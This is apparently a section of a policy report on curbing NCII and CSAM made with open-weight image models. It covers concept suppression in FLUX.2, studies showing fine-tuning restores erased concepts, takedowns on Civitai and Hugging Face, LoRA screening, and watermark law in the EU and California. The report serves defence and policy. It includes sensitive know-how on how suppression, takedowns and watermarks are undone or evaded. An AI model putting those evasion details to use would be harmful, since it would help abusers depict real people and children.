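In February 2026, Black Forest Labs published results for its five FLUX.2 models, which have 4 to 32 billion parameters. The company had filtered nude and pornographic pictures out of the training data. It then put the models through several rounds of suppression, aimed at both written requests and edits to uploaded photographs.

Cinder, the outside firm that the company hired, tested early, intermediate and final versions of the models, along with other developers' open-weight models. It used about 3,800 prompts, some of which asked for abusive images directly while others disguised the request. Human labellers judged the results. To decide whether a picture might be NCII, they considered whether the person was undressed and still identifiable. The company reports three main findings:

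- The FLUX.2 models failed less than a tenth as often as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.
- Suppression reduced failures by 77 to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models.
- The small "klein" models, which the company expects most people to run at home, failed least often.

The second finding is the best evidence of what suppression achieves, because the comparison with rivals also reflects differences in training data. The range is wider than it looks, since a 77% reduction leaves 23 of every 100 original failures and a 98% reduction leaves two.

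The company published each model's failure rate only relative to that of the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. A model with a tenth of Hunyuan's rate would fail on about 190 of the 3,800 prompts if Hunyuan failed on half of them, but on only 19 if Hunyuan failed on 5%.

Rival models may also set a low standard. *No Safe Dose*, whose first author works at Black Forest Labs, tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year, though this counts hateful and violent pictures as well as sexual ones.

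Black Forest Labs commissioned the evaluation, and it did not cover altered models. The company expects its safeguards to increase the skill, data and computing power an abuser needs, but has not measured by how much. No outside group appears to have repeated the tests on FLUX.2. The nearest independent work, *Open Models, Open Risks* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026), surveyed more than 200 image models on Hugging Face. Many derivative models kept some of their safeguards, while others were high-risk, including some that looked harmless. Alteration evidently doesn't always remove a safeguard, but the survey can't show how hard the safeguards in FLUX.2 are to remove, because it covered only models that people chose to upload.

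### What later fine-tuning undoes

Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Later experiments have contradicted this. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, suppressed guns in Stable Diffusion with seven methods, including a new one of their own called SHACE. They then fine-tuned each model on four pictures of a dog and used an automated attack to try to make it produce guns:

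| Method | Attacks that succeeded before fine-tuning | Attacks that succeeded afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ESD (Gandikota and colleagues' method) | 20% | 51% |
| Co-Erasing | 10% | 48% |
| ResAlign | 36% | 56% |
| UCE | 36% | 48% |
| SPM | 60% | 68% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 64% | 70% |
| SHACE | 10% | 16% |

The dog pictures had nothing to do with guns, so harmless fine-tuning can weaken suppression by accident, just as it can weaken filtering. But with a different attack, ESD's failure rate fell from 47% to 24% after the same fine-tuning. Most of the published rates are multiples of 2%, as they would be if each test used 50 prompts, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

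Deliberate retraining restores suppressed content faster. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) used ESD to suppress Van Gogh's style and then fine-tuned the model on pictures in that style. The model could imitate the style again after about 100 steps, each a small adjustment to its weights. A model treated with ESD to suppress explicit content also quickly regained the ability to produce it. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that most current suppression methods are brittle but still regard them as a useful barrier.

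### Methods designed to survive fine-tuning

GIFT, the method that Abdalla and colleagues propose, tries to make a model a poor starting point for learning the unwanted concept. It alternates between two kinds of training. One is ordinary training on safe pictures, which preserves the model's other abilities. The other uses examples of the unwanted pictures and minimises

−E + βN,

where E is the model's error on those pictures and N measures how far its internal activity is from random noise. Minimising −E makes the model worse at the concept. Minimising N scrambles the internal information from which it could relearn the concept, and β sets the balance between the two.

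Abdalla and colleagues applied GIFT to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then fine-tuned it on 20 explicit images. After 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps, the model still produced noise or failed pictures when prompted for explicit content, but it could still learn harmless subjects. An earlier method, IMMA, also blocked explicit content but left the model much worse at learning anything else.

Running 2,500 steps would not delay an abuser for long. It would take 42 minutes at one second per step, or about seven hours at ten seconds per step, which someone could leave running overnight. Each of the experiments needed only one professional graphics card. The time and hardware required are enough to discourage a casual user, but they would not stop an organised offender, who could also switch to a model without such protection.

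However, the protection was still holding when the test ended at 2,500 steps, so this kind of retraining could take many more steps to succeed. It could also take fewer for other concepts. GIFT blocked Van Gogh's style completely for only about 600 steps. After that, the model began to reproduce its training pictures, though it still couldn't apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. That remaining limit is useful to an artist, but it would be much less reassuring if the training pictures were intimate images of a real person.

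GIFT also suppresses only one concept at a time and needs representative examples of it. This is a serious obstacle for CSAM, because a developer cannot lawfully collect the examples. Abdalla and colleagues do not promise full protection and warn that more sophisticated methods could bypass GIFT.

Li and colleagues found that certain attention heads, small units that combine information from different parts of the input, change little when people fine-tune a model. Fine-tuning also tends to return these heads towards their original state, which undoes any suppression that depended on them. The researchers' method, SHACE, therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged and modifies other parts of the model.

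After the dog training, the attack success rate on the same model rose from 4% to 44% without this restriction and from 10% to 16% with it. But protecting 30 randomly chosen heads limited the rise almost as well, from 34% to 42%. The choice of heads seems to affect how well the suppression works at first more than how long it lasts. Li and colleagues tested SHACE only against fine-tuning on unrelated subjects, and they acknowledge that it offers no guarantee against someone who retrains the model on the suppressed concept.

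Results for such methods also depend heavily on what researchers assume an abuser will do. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested four methods similar to GIFT and found that protection often weakened or disappeared when the retraining differed from what the developer had prepared for. They did not test GIFT itself, but its published results also come from a narrow range of attacks.

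### Testing a model that people can alter

Testing a model as shipped suits a hosted service, but for an open-weight model it covers only use by people who never alter the model. Two models could each produce suppressed content on 1% of test prompts, yet one might regain the suppressed ability after 100 steps of fine-tuning and the other only after 10,000.

To detect this difference, testers would have to fine-tune each model, as Casper and colleagues recommend. They would try several fine-tuning methods within a fixed limit, such as one day on a home graphics card, and record how often the model produced the suppressed concept as training went on. They would repeat this with a version that had never undergone suppression. If that version produced the concept in 50% of attempts after 100 steps, and the suppressed version needed 3,000 steps to reach the same rate, suppression would have added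 2,900 steps.

Testers should also fine-tune the model on harmless subjects to see whether ordinary users would weaken the safeguard by accident and whether the model can still learn the subjects they want to teach it. The results would help regulators apply the EU's ban, which depends partly on whether abuse requires a "significant technical modification".

Stability AI's *Annual Integrity Transparency Report* describes a more limited approach that the company used between April 2024 and April 2025. Its testers ask for adult nudity and sexual activity, and treat a model's ability to produce these as a warning that it might produce CSAM. If they find a harmful ability, the company trains the model further to remove it before release. A British police unit that investigates online child abuse also tested Stable Diffusion 3 before its release and could not make it generate CSAM. Stability AI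 says it tested all its models and found no problems related to CSAM.

This is a sensible first check, and involving the police makes it more credible. But the tests relied on prompts, so they covered only the models as shipped. If someone later restores a model's ability to depict nudity, its ability to depict children becomes dangerous again, and having passed the original test offers little reassurance. Stability AI also uses "safety LoRAs", add-ons that make a model safer. These protect downloaded copies only if the company merges them into the weights, because users can leave out a separate file.

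The legal risk of testing for CSAM explains part of the gap, since even the UK's testing defence is not yet operational. Developers can lawfully run the full test on a harmless stand-in, such as guns or an art style. Where the law allows, they can also run it on adult nudity, using pictures of consenting performers. Nobody has established how closely the results would match those for CSAM, but stand-ins are still useful for comparing methods. If retraining a model on a few pictures of a dog weakens a safeguard, that safeguard is unlikely to withstand retraining meant to remove it.

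## What removing models from sharing sites achieves

Once someone has restored an ability that a developer suppressed, most other people get the altered model from a sharing site. If the site removes it, they have to find another copy or restore the ability themselves. Sites can also remove models whose developers took no precautions. Kamachee and colleagues argue that sites foreseeably amplify the harm if they don't look for abusive models on their own initiative.

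### Images, derivative models and base models

People use the word "takedown" for three different measures:

| What the site removes | How it can recognise copies | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An image | Perceptual hashes, which also match resized copies | The model that made the image |
| A derivative model, such as a LoRA | Exact file hashes, names and descriptions | Downloaded copies, the base model and the means to train a replacement |
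| A base model | Exact file hashes, names and descriptions | Downloaded copies and the derivatives people have already made |

The 48-hour rule in the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only images. Sites can also recognise images much more reliably than models, because exact hashes of model files miss altered copies. Researchers are developing fingerprints that would identify a model even after someone altered it, but Mai and colleagues consider these methods too immature to rely on.

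### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

In August 2024 the AI company Runway deleted its original Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5. It is unclear whether it did so out of concern about abuse. Programs that downloaded the model from that page stopped working until someone updated the address, and newcomers following old tutorials reached a dead link. But another account soon uploaded a copy to Hugging Face, and the deletion did not affect copies on people's computers or the thousands of derivatives on other sites.

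Those derivatives were still widely available almost two years later. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) surveyed models advertised for prohibited uses and found 22,135 that named a base model. Of these, 4,812 (22%) were built on the first two generations of Stable Diffusion. Many probably predate the withdrawal, so the figure is evidence that old derivatives survive, but not that people keep making new ones.

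Withdrawing a base model would achieve much more in the first days after its release, before people have copied it and built on it. By August 2024, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for almost two years.

A developer has more influence over companies that run its models openly. In July 2025, Stability AI changed its terms to prohibit sexually explicit images. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) said the site was removing Stability AI's core models from its image generator to comply. That ended one hosted use of the models within days, but the new terms could not stop anyone from running a copy at home.

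### Civitai's changes in 2025

Civitai tightened its rules on derivative models in 2025, mainly because payment companies threatened its income. On April 23 it banned several kinds of extreme content, including depictions of incest and self-harm. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site also made content depicting real people harder to find and stopped creators from earning money from it. Civitai still allowed models of real people.

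These concessions did not satisfy the company that processed Civitai's card payments. In May, Civitai announced it would stop taking cards on the 23rd, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Customers could then no longer buy memberships or the virtual currency used to generate images.

On May 22, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, whether celebrities or private individuals, even when the pictures are innocent. Civitai said in *Policy Update* (2025) that specialist payment companies required the change before they would continue talks. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, reports that Civitai also cited new AI rules in the United States and Europe.

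A ban this broad applies to LoRAs trained only to reproduce a woman's face, which Civitai's earlier rule against sexual depictions did not cover. It also removes models with lawful uses, such as satire of politicians.

Civitai later turned its safe-for-work version into a separate site and told users they could pay by card there. In April 2026 it moved its full catalogue, including adult content, to a second site that accepts only cryptocurrency, according to Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a competitor's marketing page. Payment companies can therefore make a site change its rules within weeks, but they lose influence over any part of the business that stops using them. They also object to lawful adult content, so their demands are a poor substitute for a rule about consent.

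### Copies on Hugging Face

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted the models of real people it had banned, and its users spent that time saving them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort, with hundreds of members in a chat group and software that copied models in batches. By July 2025 the reporter had found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Their pages used generic names such as "Test model" and didn't show whom they depicted, but a separate website identified each file.

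Wagner and Cetinic had given the reporter a list of the deleted models with their file hashes. Hugging Face could have used the same list to find exact copies without opening any images. Matching hashes would not have caught altered files, but it would have been an easy first step.

Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the copies that 404 Media found covered at most a tenth of them. Some of the rest may have been on Hugging Face in altered form, on other sites or in private collections. Archivists had a reason to save the most popular models first, so the surviving copies could have accounted for much more than a tenth of the deleted models' actual use.

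Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. When Transformer asked about similar models a week later, a spokeswoman said the company was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines, and invited people to report it. Hugging Face then removed some of the models Transformer had listed but did not ban the prolific uploaders, and Transformer soon found many more models from the same accounts.

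Payment companies also pressured the sharing site Tensor.Art that summer. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that the site "temporarily" restricted models for pornography and for depicting real celebrities.

### A survey of eight sites

Wang and colleagues provide the broadest evidence of what happened to such models across sites. They collected the usage policies of seven sharing sites and listed every use that at least one of them prohibited or restricted. They then searched those sites, and an archive with no published content policy, for 99 related keywords. An AI model read the names, descriptions and sample pictures of the results. By the end of May 2026, the researchers had identified 23,947 models advertised for such uses:

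| Site | Models |
|---|---|
| Civitai | 10,678 |
| The archive | 8,318 |
| LiblibAI | 1,708 |
| Shakker | 1,015 |
| SeaArt | 806 |
| TensorArt | 781 |
| Hugging Face | 621 |
| ModelScope | 20 |

About 76% of the models were for sexual content and 38% for copying protected characters or other intellectual property, with some in both groups. The researchers classified 935 under deepfakes and the likenesses of real people, and 1,105 under sexual content involving minors.

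The total counts each version of a model, and each copy on another site, separately. Many of the models also break no rule on the site that hosts them. The largest category, sexualised poses and similar content, includes 17,499 models, but only three of the seven sites with policies restrict it. About 12% of the labels the AI classifier assigned in a test were wrong. Wang and colleagues still call their total a lower bound, because a keyword search misses models whose uploaders hide their purpose.

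In the survey, 9,760 models (40.76%) were mirrored, meaning that their pages showed they came from another site. Most of these, 8,318, were in the archive, where every entry is a copy by definition. On the other seven sites, only 1,442 of 15,629 models (9%) were labelled as copies. Uploaders also linked to the same model on another site in the descriptions of 8.74% of all the models, which helps people find alternatives.

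Wang and colleagues also report that 11.99% of the models remained available after a ban. This means that 997 of the archive's 8,318 entries had been removed from Civitai but were still reachable through the archive. It doesn't mean that 12% of banned models remained available, because calculating that share would require the total number of models of these kinds that Civitai had removed.

The survey recorded a mass move to the archive on April 24, 2025, the day after Civitai's first policy update. April had the largest increase in models of any month, and the archive accounted for 61.87% of the new entries. Of the archive's share, 78.91% came from Civitai on April 24. These percentages and the number of new models on Civitai imply that the archive added at least 570 models that day. Wang and colleagues suggest that the new policy influenced where developers chose to put their models. But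 so many copies in one day look more like a bulk import by archivists than hundreds of separate decisions. The originals could also stay on Civitai, so "migration" may be the wrong word.

New uploads to Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, but this is weak evidence that the rules failed. The April update came a week before the end of the month, and the ban on real people came nine days before the end of May, so comparing the two months does not isolate the effect of either change. The figures also cover every kind of prohibited use in the survey, most of which Civitai had not newly banned. If the researchers could count only models still online when they searched, both figures also leave out models Civitai had already deleted.

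The archive's obvious weakness is that it mostly publishes links to files stored on other sites. Wang and colleagues traced 2,099 of its entries to 3,820 files on Hugging Face, uploaded by only 424 accounts. About 80% of the collections that held these files had a missing or empty description, which makes it hard for other users to recognise and report them. Hugging Face could check 424 accounts by hand. Archivists could open new accounts, but they would have to upload everything again and repair the links each time.

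Even if the sharing sites removed all of these models, people would still have other ways to use them. Two companies that run models for paying customers offered 3,930 of the models in the survey through their APIs, so people could use them without downloading anything. Some developers also make models to order. One network of linked accounts had 668 models on three sites and advertised 914 completed commissions. A rule for sharing sites would work better if it also covered companies that run the models and sellers who train them.

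### Whether the ban reduced harm

Hawkins and colleagues found roughly 35,000 models of real people before Civitai's ban, and Wang and colleagues found 935 across eight sites a year later. If these counts are comparable, the number fell by 97%, which would make the ban look very effective.

But the two studies counted different things. Hawkins and colleagues counted every model that Civitai users had tagged "Celebrity", including those with innocent descriptions. Wang and colleagues searched for keywords related to prohibited uses and kept only the models that their classifier was most confident about. They would have missed a LoRA of an actress uploaded as "Test model", and there were thousands of disguised copies like that. In 2025, 404 Media found more than 5,000 banned models of real people on Hugging Face, whereas Wang and colleagues found only 621 models of any prohibited kind there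 in 2026. Hugging Face may have deleted some between the two counts, but the difference suggests that Wang and colleagues missed most of the disguised copies.

The ban probably made models of real people harder to obtain. Someone who wanted a LoRA of a particular actress could no longer find one by searching for her name on the most popular site, or use one in that site's generator. But many people had already downloaded such models, and the ban did little to protect private individuals, whom abusers can target without a LoRA.

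No study has measured the ban's effect on the number of abusive images. The nearest evidence comes from Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, whose study of three other websites ran until September 2025 and so included the four months after the ban. They tested the effect of a new law and the closure of a large marketplace, both of which happened within a month of the ban. One website averaged 737 more posts of fakes a week than their method predicted, and 4chan's board for adult requests averaged 3,294 more posts of all kinds. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86% asked for AI-generated or edited sexual images of real people.

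Any reduction the ban caused in the supply of such images was too small to outweigh whatever was driving posts up on those sites. On a third website, however, posts tagged as celebrities fell to about 65 a week below the prediction, which would be expected if models of celebrities had become scarce. But the fall was not statistically significant, and users may have just stopped using the tag.

A proper before-and-after test would use the same method throughout and include a comparison group. Researchers could take the women whose models Civitai deleted and match them with equally famous women who never had one. They would then count new fakes of each group on the same forums in the months before and after the ban. If A₀ and A₁ are the monthly numbers for the first group before and after, and B₀ and B₁ are those for the second, the estimated share of fakes that the ban prevented is

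1 − (A₁/A₀) ÷ (B₁/B₀).

Suppose fakes of the first group fell from 1,000 to 700 a month, while those of the second rose from 200 to 220. Without the ban, fakes of the first group would also have been expected to rise by 10%, to 1,100, so the ban prevented about 36% of the expected fakes. The new law and the marketplace's closure should have affected both groups, so comparing the groups would largely cancel out those effects.

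The main risk is that some abusers who could not find a model of one woman targeted another instead. That would raise the second group's numbers and exaggerate the ban's benefit, so researchers should also report the total for both groups. Much of the necessary data may already exist, because one of the websites that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied mostly has a separate thread for each person.

Researchers could also measure availability by drawing 1,000 deleted models at random from Wagner and Cetinic's list and searching other sites for their hashes every month. If they found 100, they could estimate that 10% remained available as exact copies, give or take two percentage points. The test would still miss private images and victims who are not famous.

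### Screening uploads without generating images

If a site deletes models only after someone reports them, archivists have time to copy them, so a site would ideally check each upload before publishing it. But sites in the United States and several other jurisdictions cannot lawfully test whether a model can produce CSAM by prompting it to do so.

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, developed Gaussian probing, the test that uses random noise instead of written requests, to avoid this problem. If H(νⱼ, t) is the activity in selected layers of the model at step t for the noise sample νⱼ, the LoRA's signature is the average over m samples and T steps:

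Φ = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ H(νⱼ, t).

A classifier can sort LoRAs by this signature because training on a type of image changes how the model responds even to noise.

A simpler method is to classify the LoRA's weights directly, but Suriyakumar and colleagues found that this is easier to fool. Explicit LoRAs on Civitai tend to make larger changes to the base model than harmless ones, so a classifier can do well just by measuring the size of those changes. When the researchers rescaled the weights to remove this difference, the weight-based method ranked a random explicit LoRA above a random harmless one 83% of the time, down from 92%. Gaussian probing improved slightly on the same measure, from 92% to 94%.

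Working with authorised organisations, the researchers tested Gaussian probing on LoRAs made for CSAM without handling any abuse images. It identified all 18 such LoRAs for Stable Diffusion 1.5, all 34 for SDXL and all 74 for FLUX.1. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless LoRAs for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.2% for FLUX.1, for which the researchers could use only four noise samples instead of 512. It also flagged a few adult LoRAs, some of which may have been trained on abuse images.

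These results are promising, but the samples are small. Even with 18 successes out of 18, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 85%. Suriyakumar and colleagues caution that the results do not show near-perfect detection in real use. The method also detects only LoRAs trained directly on abusive material, so it would miss harmless-looking files that become dangerous when combined.

False alarms seem manageable for a large site. People trained about 1,200 LoRAs a day through Civitai in 2024. If all of them were harmless, a 1% error rate would produce 12 false alarms a day, and a 4.2% rate would produce about 51. Staff could hold those uploads while they checked the descriptions and the uploaders' other files.

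Running every upload through a large model also costs money. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes a cheaper method that examines only the file. The researchers train a classifier to recognise age using LoRAs of ordinary faces. Because most uploads have nothing to do with age, they also test whether it abstains on unrelated LoRAs instead of confidently misclassifying them.

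### Recognising a model of one person

Screening for NCII is harder than screening for CSAM because a site may need to know whom a model depicts. A classifier can learn from dozens of examples what LoRAs made for CSAM have in common, but the LoRA a site is trying to find may be the only one of a particular victim, so the classifier would have no others to learn from.

A site can identify some models for removal by reading their descriptions. Wang and colleagues found 16 models whose descriptions said that they had been trained on a particular content creator's social media pictures. But an uploader can hide the identity of a former girlfriend, for example, just by leaving her name out of the description.

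If a woman suspects that a model depicts her, and the model is a LoRA that has learned only her face, the site could check by generating an ordinary portrait. Running the same check on a model specialised in sexual images might create another sexual image of her, so Mai and colleagues suggest comparing her photograph with the model's weights instead. Researchers have partly reconstructed people's faces from LoRA weights alone, but nobody has shown that this is reliable enough for deciding what to remove.

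Checking every upload against a register of victims would require far greater accuracy than answering one woman's request. With 10,000 people on the register and 1,000 uploads a day, a site would make 10 million comparisons daily. Even if only one comparison in 100,000 produced a false match, staff would have to review 100 a day. The register would also hold photographs of people who have already been abused, so a leak could expose them again.

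A site that bans all models of real people, as Civitai does, doesn't have to match a model to a particular victim. It still has to tell a real woman from an invented one, though, and it may have no way to do this if she is not famous and the uploader lies. It could instead require uploaders of any realistic human likeness to prove that the person consented or does not exist. That would deter some artists who make invented characters, and it would work only on sites willing to enforce it.

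## What watermarks and provenance metadata achieve

Watermarks and provenance metadata can help people recognise pictures made with a model, even after a sharing site has removed the model. A watermark is a hidden signal in an image that shows a model made it. Provenance metadata is signed information attached to the image file that records how the image was made. The EU and California both began requiring such marks in August 2026. Hosted services can add them to every picture, but people who run downloaded models can often leave them out.

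### Three ways to mark a picture

The simplest design is metadata. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When a hosted service makes a picture, it writes a record into the file with details such as the company's name and the time, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can then check whether the record has changed. But the record is separate from the pixels, so many ordinary ways of copying a picture don't preserve it. Mai and colleagues also describe stripping metadata as already widespread among people who make NCII and CSAM.

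Someone running open weights can omit the metadata, because software on their own computer writes the file. Signing is difficult even for users who want to do it. A company can keep its signing key on its own servers, but anyone could use a key supplied with a download to sign a false record.

The second design is a watermark that separate code adds to the finished picture. The code changes many pixels slightly, in a pattern that people can't see but a detector can read. Because the watermark is in the picture itself, it can survive when the metadata is lost. Customers of a hosted service have no access to this code, but people who download a model can leave it out. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that users of the open-source Stable Diffusion could switch off its watermark with almost no effort.

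They proposed a third design, which trains the watermark into the model's weights. It changes only the image decoder, which produces the final pixels. The researchers first trained a separate network, the extractor, to read a 48-bit message hidden in a picture, even after cropping or compression. They then chose a fixed signature of 48 ones and zeros and fine-tuned the decoder to minimise

L = Lₘ + λLᵢ,

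where Lₘ measures how far the extractor's reading is from the signature, Lᵢ measures how visibly the picture differs from the original decoder's version, and λ sets the balance between the two. This took 100 training steps, fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one graphics processor.

To omit the watermark, a person running these weights would have to change the model itself, because no separate step adds the mark. Anyone who has the weights can try this, so the design makes the watermark harder to avoid but not permanent.

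### The arithmetic of a 48-bit mark

To check a picture, the extractor reads 48 bits from it and counts how many match the signature. Call this number M. In an unmarked picture, each bit should match by chance half the time, like a coin toss, so M will usually be close to 24. The chance of at least τ matches is

P(M ≥ τ) = [C(48, τ) + C(48, τ + 1) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸,

where C(48, i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of 48. If 41 or more matches count as a hit, 87,825,941 of the roughly 281 trillion possible readings qualify. An unmarked picture therefore passes by chance about 3 times in 10 million.

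A platform that checked a billion unmarked pictures a day for watermarks would wrongly flag about 312 of them. The best detector Fernandez and colleagues knew of in 2023 that worked without watermarks found only half of AI-generated pictures and wrongly flagged one in 100 others, which would mean 10 million false alarms a day on the same platform. Detectors of that kind were still not reliable enough in June 2026 to satisfy EU law on their own, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

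The formula works only if the bits behave like independent coin tosses. At first, the extractor's readings of unmarked pictures were biased and correlated, and the researchers had to correct this before they could rely on the formula.

A detector also has to find the pictures that carry a mark. With a threshold that allows one false alarm in a billion, Fernandez and colleagues detected the mark in 99% of unedited pictures, 84% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65% of pictures that had been cropped, brightened and compressed.

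Detection can fall sharply once editing damages enough bits. Suppose each bit independently has a 90% chance of being correct after an edit. About 90% of marked pictures would still have 41 or more matching bits. If that chance fell to 80%, only about 23% would. A watermark with good reported results for light edits may therefore fail under slightly heavier ones.

The same method can trace a picture to a particular copy of a model if the developer gives each customer a copy with a different signature. Fernandez and colleagues estimated that, with 100,000 copies, they could identify the right one for 98% of unedited pictures and 40% of pictures with the combined edits. But each signature needs its own fine-tuned decoder, which *METR* (2024), a paper proposing another watermark, describes as unworkable for a service with millions of users. When a developer publishes open weights, everyone normally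 downloads the same file, so the mark identifies the model but not the person who used it. Even if the developer gave each registered user a separate copy, one person could pass a copy to another, and the mark would then point to the wrong person.

### Editing and later fine-tuning

Recent work supports some confidence that watermarks survive ordinary editing. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), which includes *The Stable Signature* as a chapter, describes that method's watermarks as robust to strong changes to the image. The experts who drafted the EU code were more cautious, concluding that in most cases no single marking technique is effective, robust, reliable and interoperable enough to meet the law's requirements, especially for pictures that people share online.

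Mai and colleagues cite four earlier works on whether fine-tuning can remove watermarks and call the findings mixed. One likely reason is that the result depends on which part of the model holds the watermark. Stable Signature puts its mark in the image decoder, while LoRA training usually alters the denoising network, so an illustrator who trains a LoRA on her own style would usually leave the mark intact. A mark in another part of the model might not survive the same training. Deliberate removal is a much harder test than fine-tuning for another purpose, so developers should report results for both.

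Developers also can't add watermarks to copies of a model that are already on other people's computers. Stable Diffusion seems to have produced many of the fakes that Cui and colleagues found on 4chan, and many copies of it have no watermark in their weights.

### Deception, investigation and harm

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* justify the EU's rules by citing the risks of misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception. Watermarks and metadata suit these problems well, because a forged photograph of a politician is much less persuasive once viewers know it is fake.

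A fake nude can hurt its victim even if nobody believes it. Grok posted its fakes from its own account, so viewers had little need for a watermark to know that AI had made them, but the women in them were still humiliated. The code's drafters did not aim to prevent this harm. Creatives Unite's *Roadmap to August*, which discusses an earlier draft, explains that it applies only to lawful deepfakes and leaves illegal ones to the criminal law.

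A mark can still help some victims. A teacher whose employer receives a fake nude could use the mark to show that the picture isn't genuine, and a blackmailer's threat may lose some of its power. However, partial marking could make things worse for people targeted with unmarked models. Suppose 100 intimate pictures are circulating, half genuine and half fake, and 40 of the fakes carry a mark. Of the 60 unmarked pictures, 50 are genuine. Someone who knows this would think an unmarked picture 83% likely to be real, compared with 50% if no pictures had marks. A woman depicted in one of the ten unmarked fakes would find it harder to convince people that the picture is fake.

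Marks are probably more useful to investigators. Mai and colleagues explain that a watermarked image on a seized device shows which model produced it, which can help the police distinguish someone who made an image from someone who only downloaded it. This matters in England and Wales, where creating NCII is itself an offence. A downloaded image would carry the same mark, so the mark alone is not enough. It is much stronger evidence if the police also find the model on the device, along with prompts or unfinished versions of the image.

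Investigators can't treat a mark as proof that a scene is invented, because someone may have used an AI editor to alter a genuine photograph. In a CSAM case, treating every marked image as wholly synthetic could lead the police to overlook a real child in danger. The EU code encourages companies to record what kind of change their system made, such as removing an object. That record would help, but only while the metadata remains attached.

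No study appears to have measured whether watermarks or metadata reduce the number of abusive images or of people harmed. Most directly, they could do so by helping platforms block marked sexual images. If 30% of the fakes posted to a platform had a watermark, and 65% of those watermarks remained readable after editing, the platform could block at most about 20% of the fakes. The actual share of fakes with a watermark is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by running the companies' detectors on a sample of abusive images that they already hold lawfully, which would at least show how much of the abuse marking could affect.

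### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark AI-generated or manipulated images in a format that software can read. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty began on August 2, 2026, but according to the European Commission, providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply.

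The code of practice sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but the European Commission says companies that do not sign must show that their own measures are adequate. Signatories must mark images with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They must also offer a free way to check for both, although smaller companies may charge people who make very large numbers of checks.

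As with the EU's nudification ban, a free licence does not exempt a developer from this duty. But the European Commission (2026) states that the duty legally binds only providers of AI systems, though model developers may sign the code voluntarily. A company that builds an app around FLUX or Qwen therefore has to mark its pictures. A developer that publishes weights has to do the same only if the release counts as a system, which is as uncertain here as it is under the ban.

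The drafters considered a stricter approach to open weights. The first draft suggested that developers should encode marks in the weights of open-weight models during training, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Cooley. WITNESS (2026), a human-rights group, later told the drafters that the second draft's requirements for open-weight models needed strengthening. The final version only encourages developers to watermark at the model level, which the code defines as optional.

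The code makes two further allowances. Signatories must normally keep their signing keys secure, except where a local installation makes this impossible. They must also prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata, but a developer using a free and open-source licence need only say in the documentation that keeping it is good practice. These allowances sensibly reflect what open developers can control, but they let a release comply with the code even when a private user can easily produce unmarked pictures with it. The robustness requirement might justify a stricter reading of the Act, because training a mark into the weights is technically feasible for at least some models, but the courts have not yet decided this.

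### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and delayed its start until August 2, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) sets out the main duties. Developers must put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, offer users a visible one and provide a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Only public authorities can enforce the Act, so someone shown in an unmarked fake can't use it to sue the developer.

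The Act first applied only to systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. That threshold was hard to apply to open weights because a developer doesn't know how many people use downloaded copies. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that SB 1000, enacted on September 30 with immediate effect, removed the threshold. The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. Read literally, this includes small open-weight developers and perhaps a hobbyist who publishes a complete fine-tuned model. A LoRA is less likely to count as a system, since it can't generate anything by itself.

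California's original rules on licensees were designed for business customers and fit open weights poorly. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) required developers that licensed their systems to include a contract term obliging licensees to keep the system's ability to add hidden disclosures. If a developer learned that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. Revocation could work against a company that runs an app, but it would achieve little against an anonymous user whose copy keeps working. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 also lack the required contract term. SB 1000 has since rewritten the duties on licensees, so the 96-hour rule may not reflect current law.

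California goes further than the EU by putting a duty on websites that distribute weights. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) covers any site or app from which Californians can download a generative system's source code or weights, whether or not they pay. This includes Hugging Face and Civitai. From January 1, 2027, such sites may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the required disclosures.

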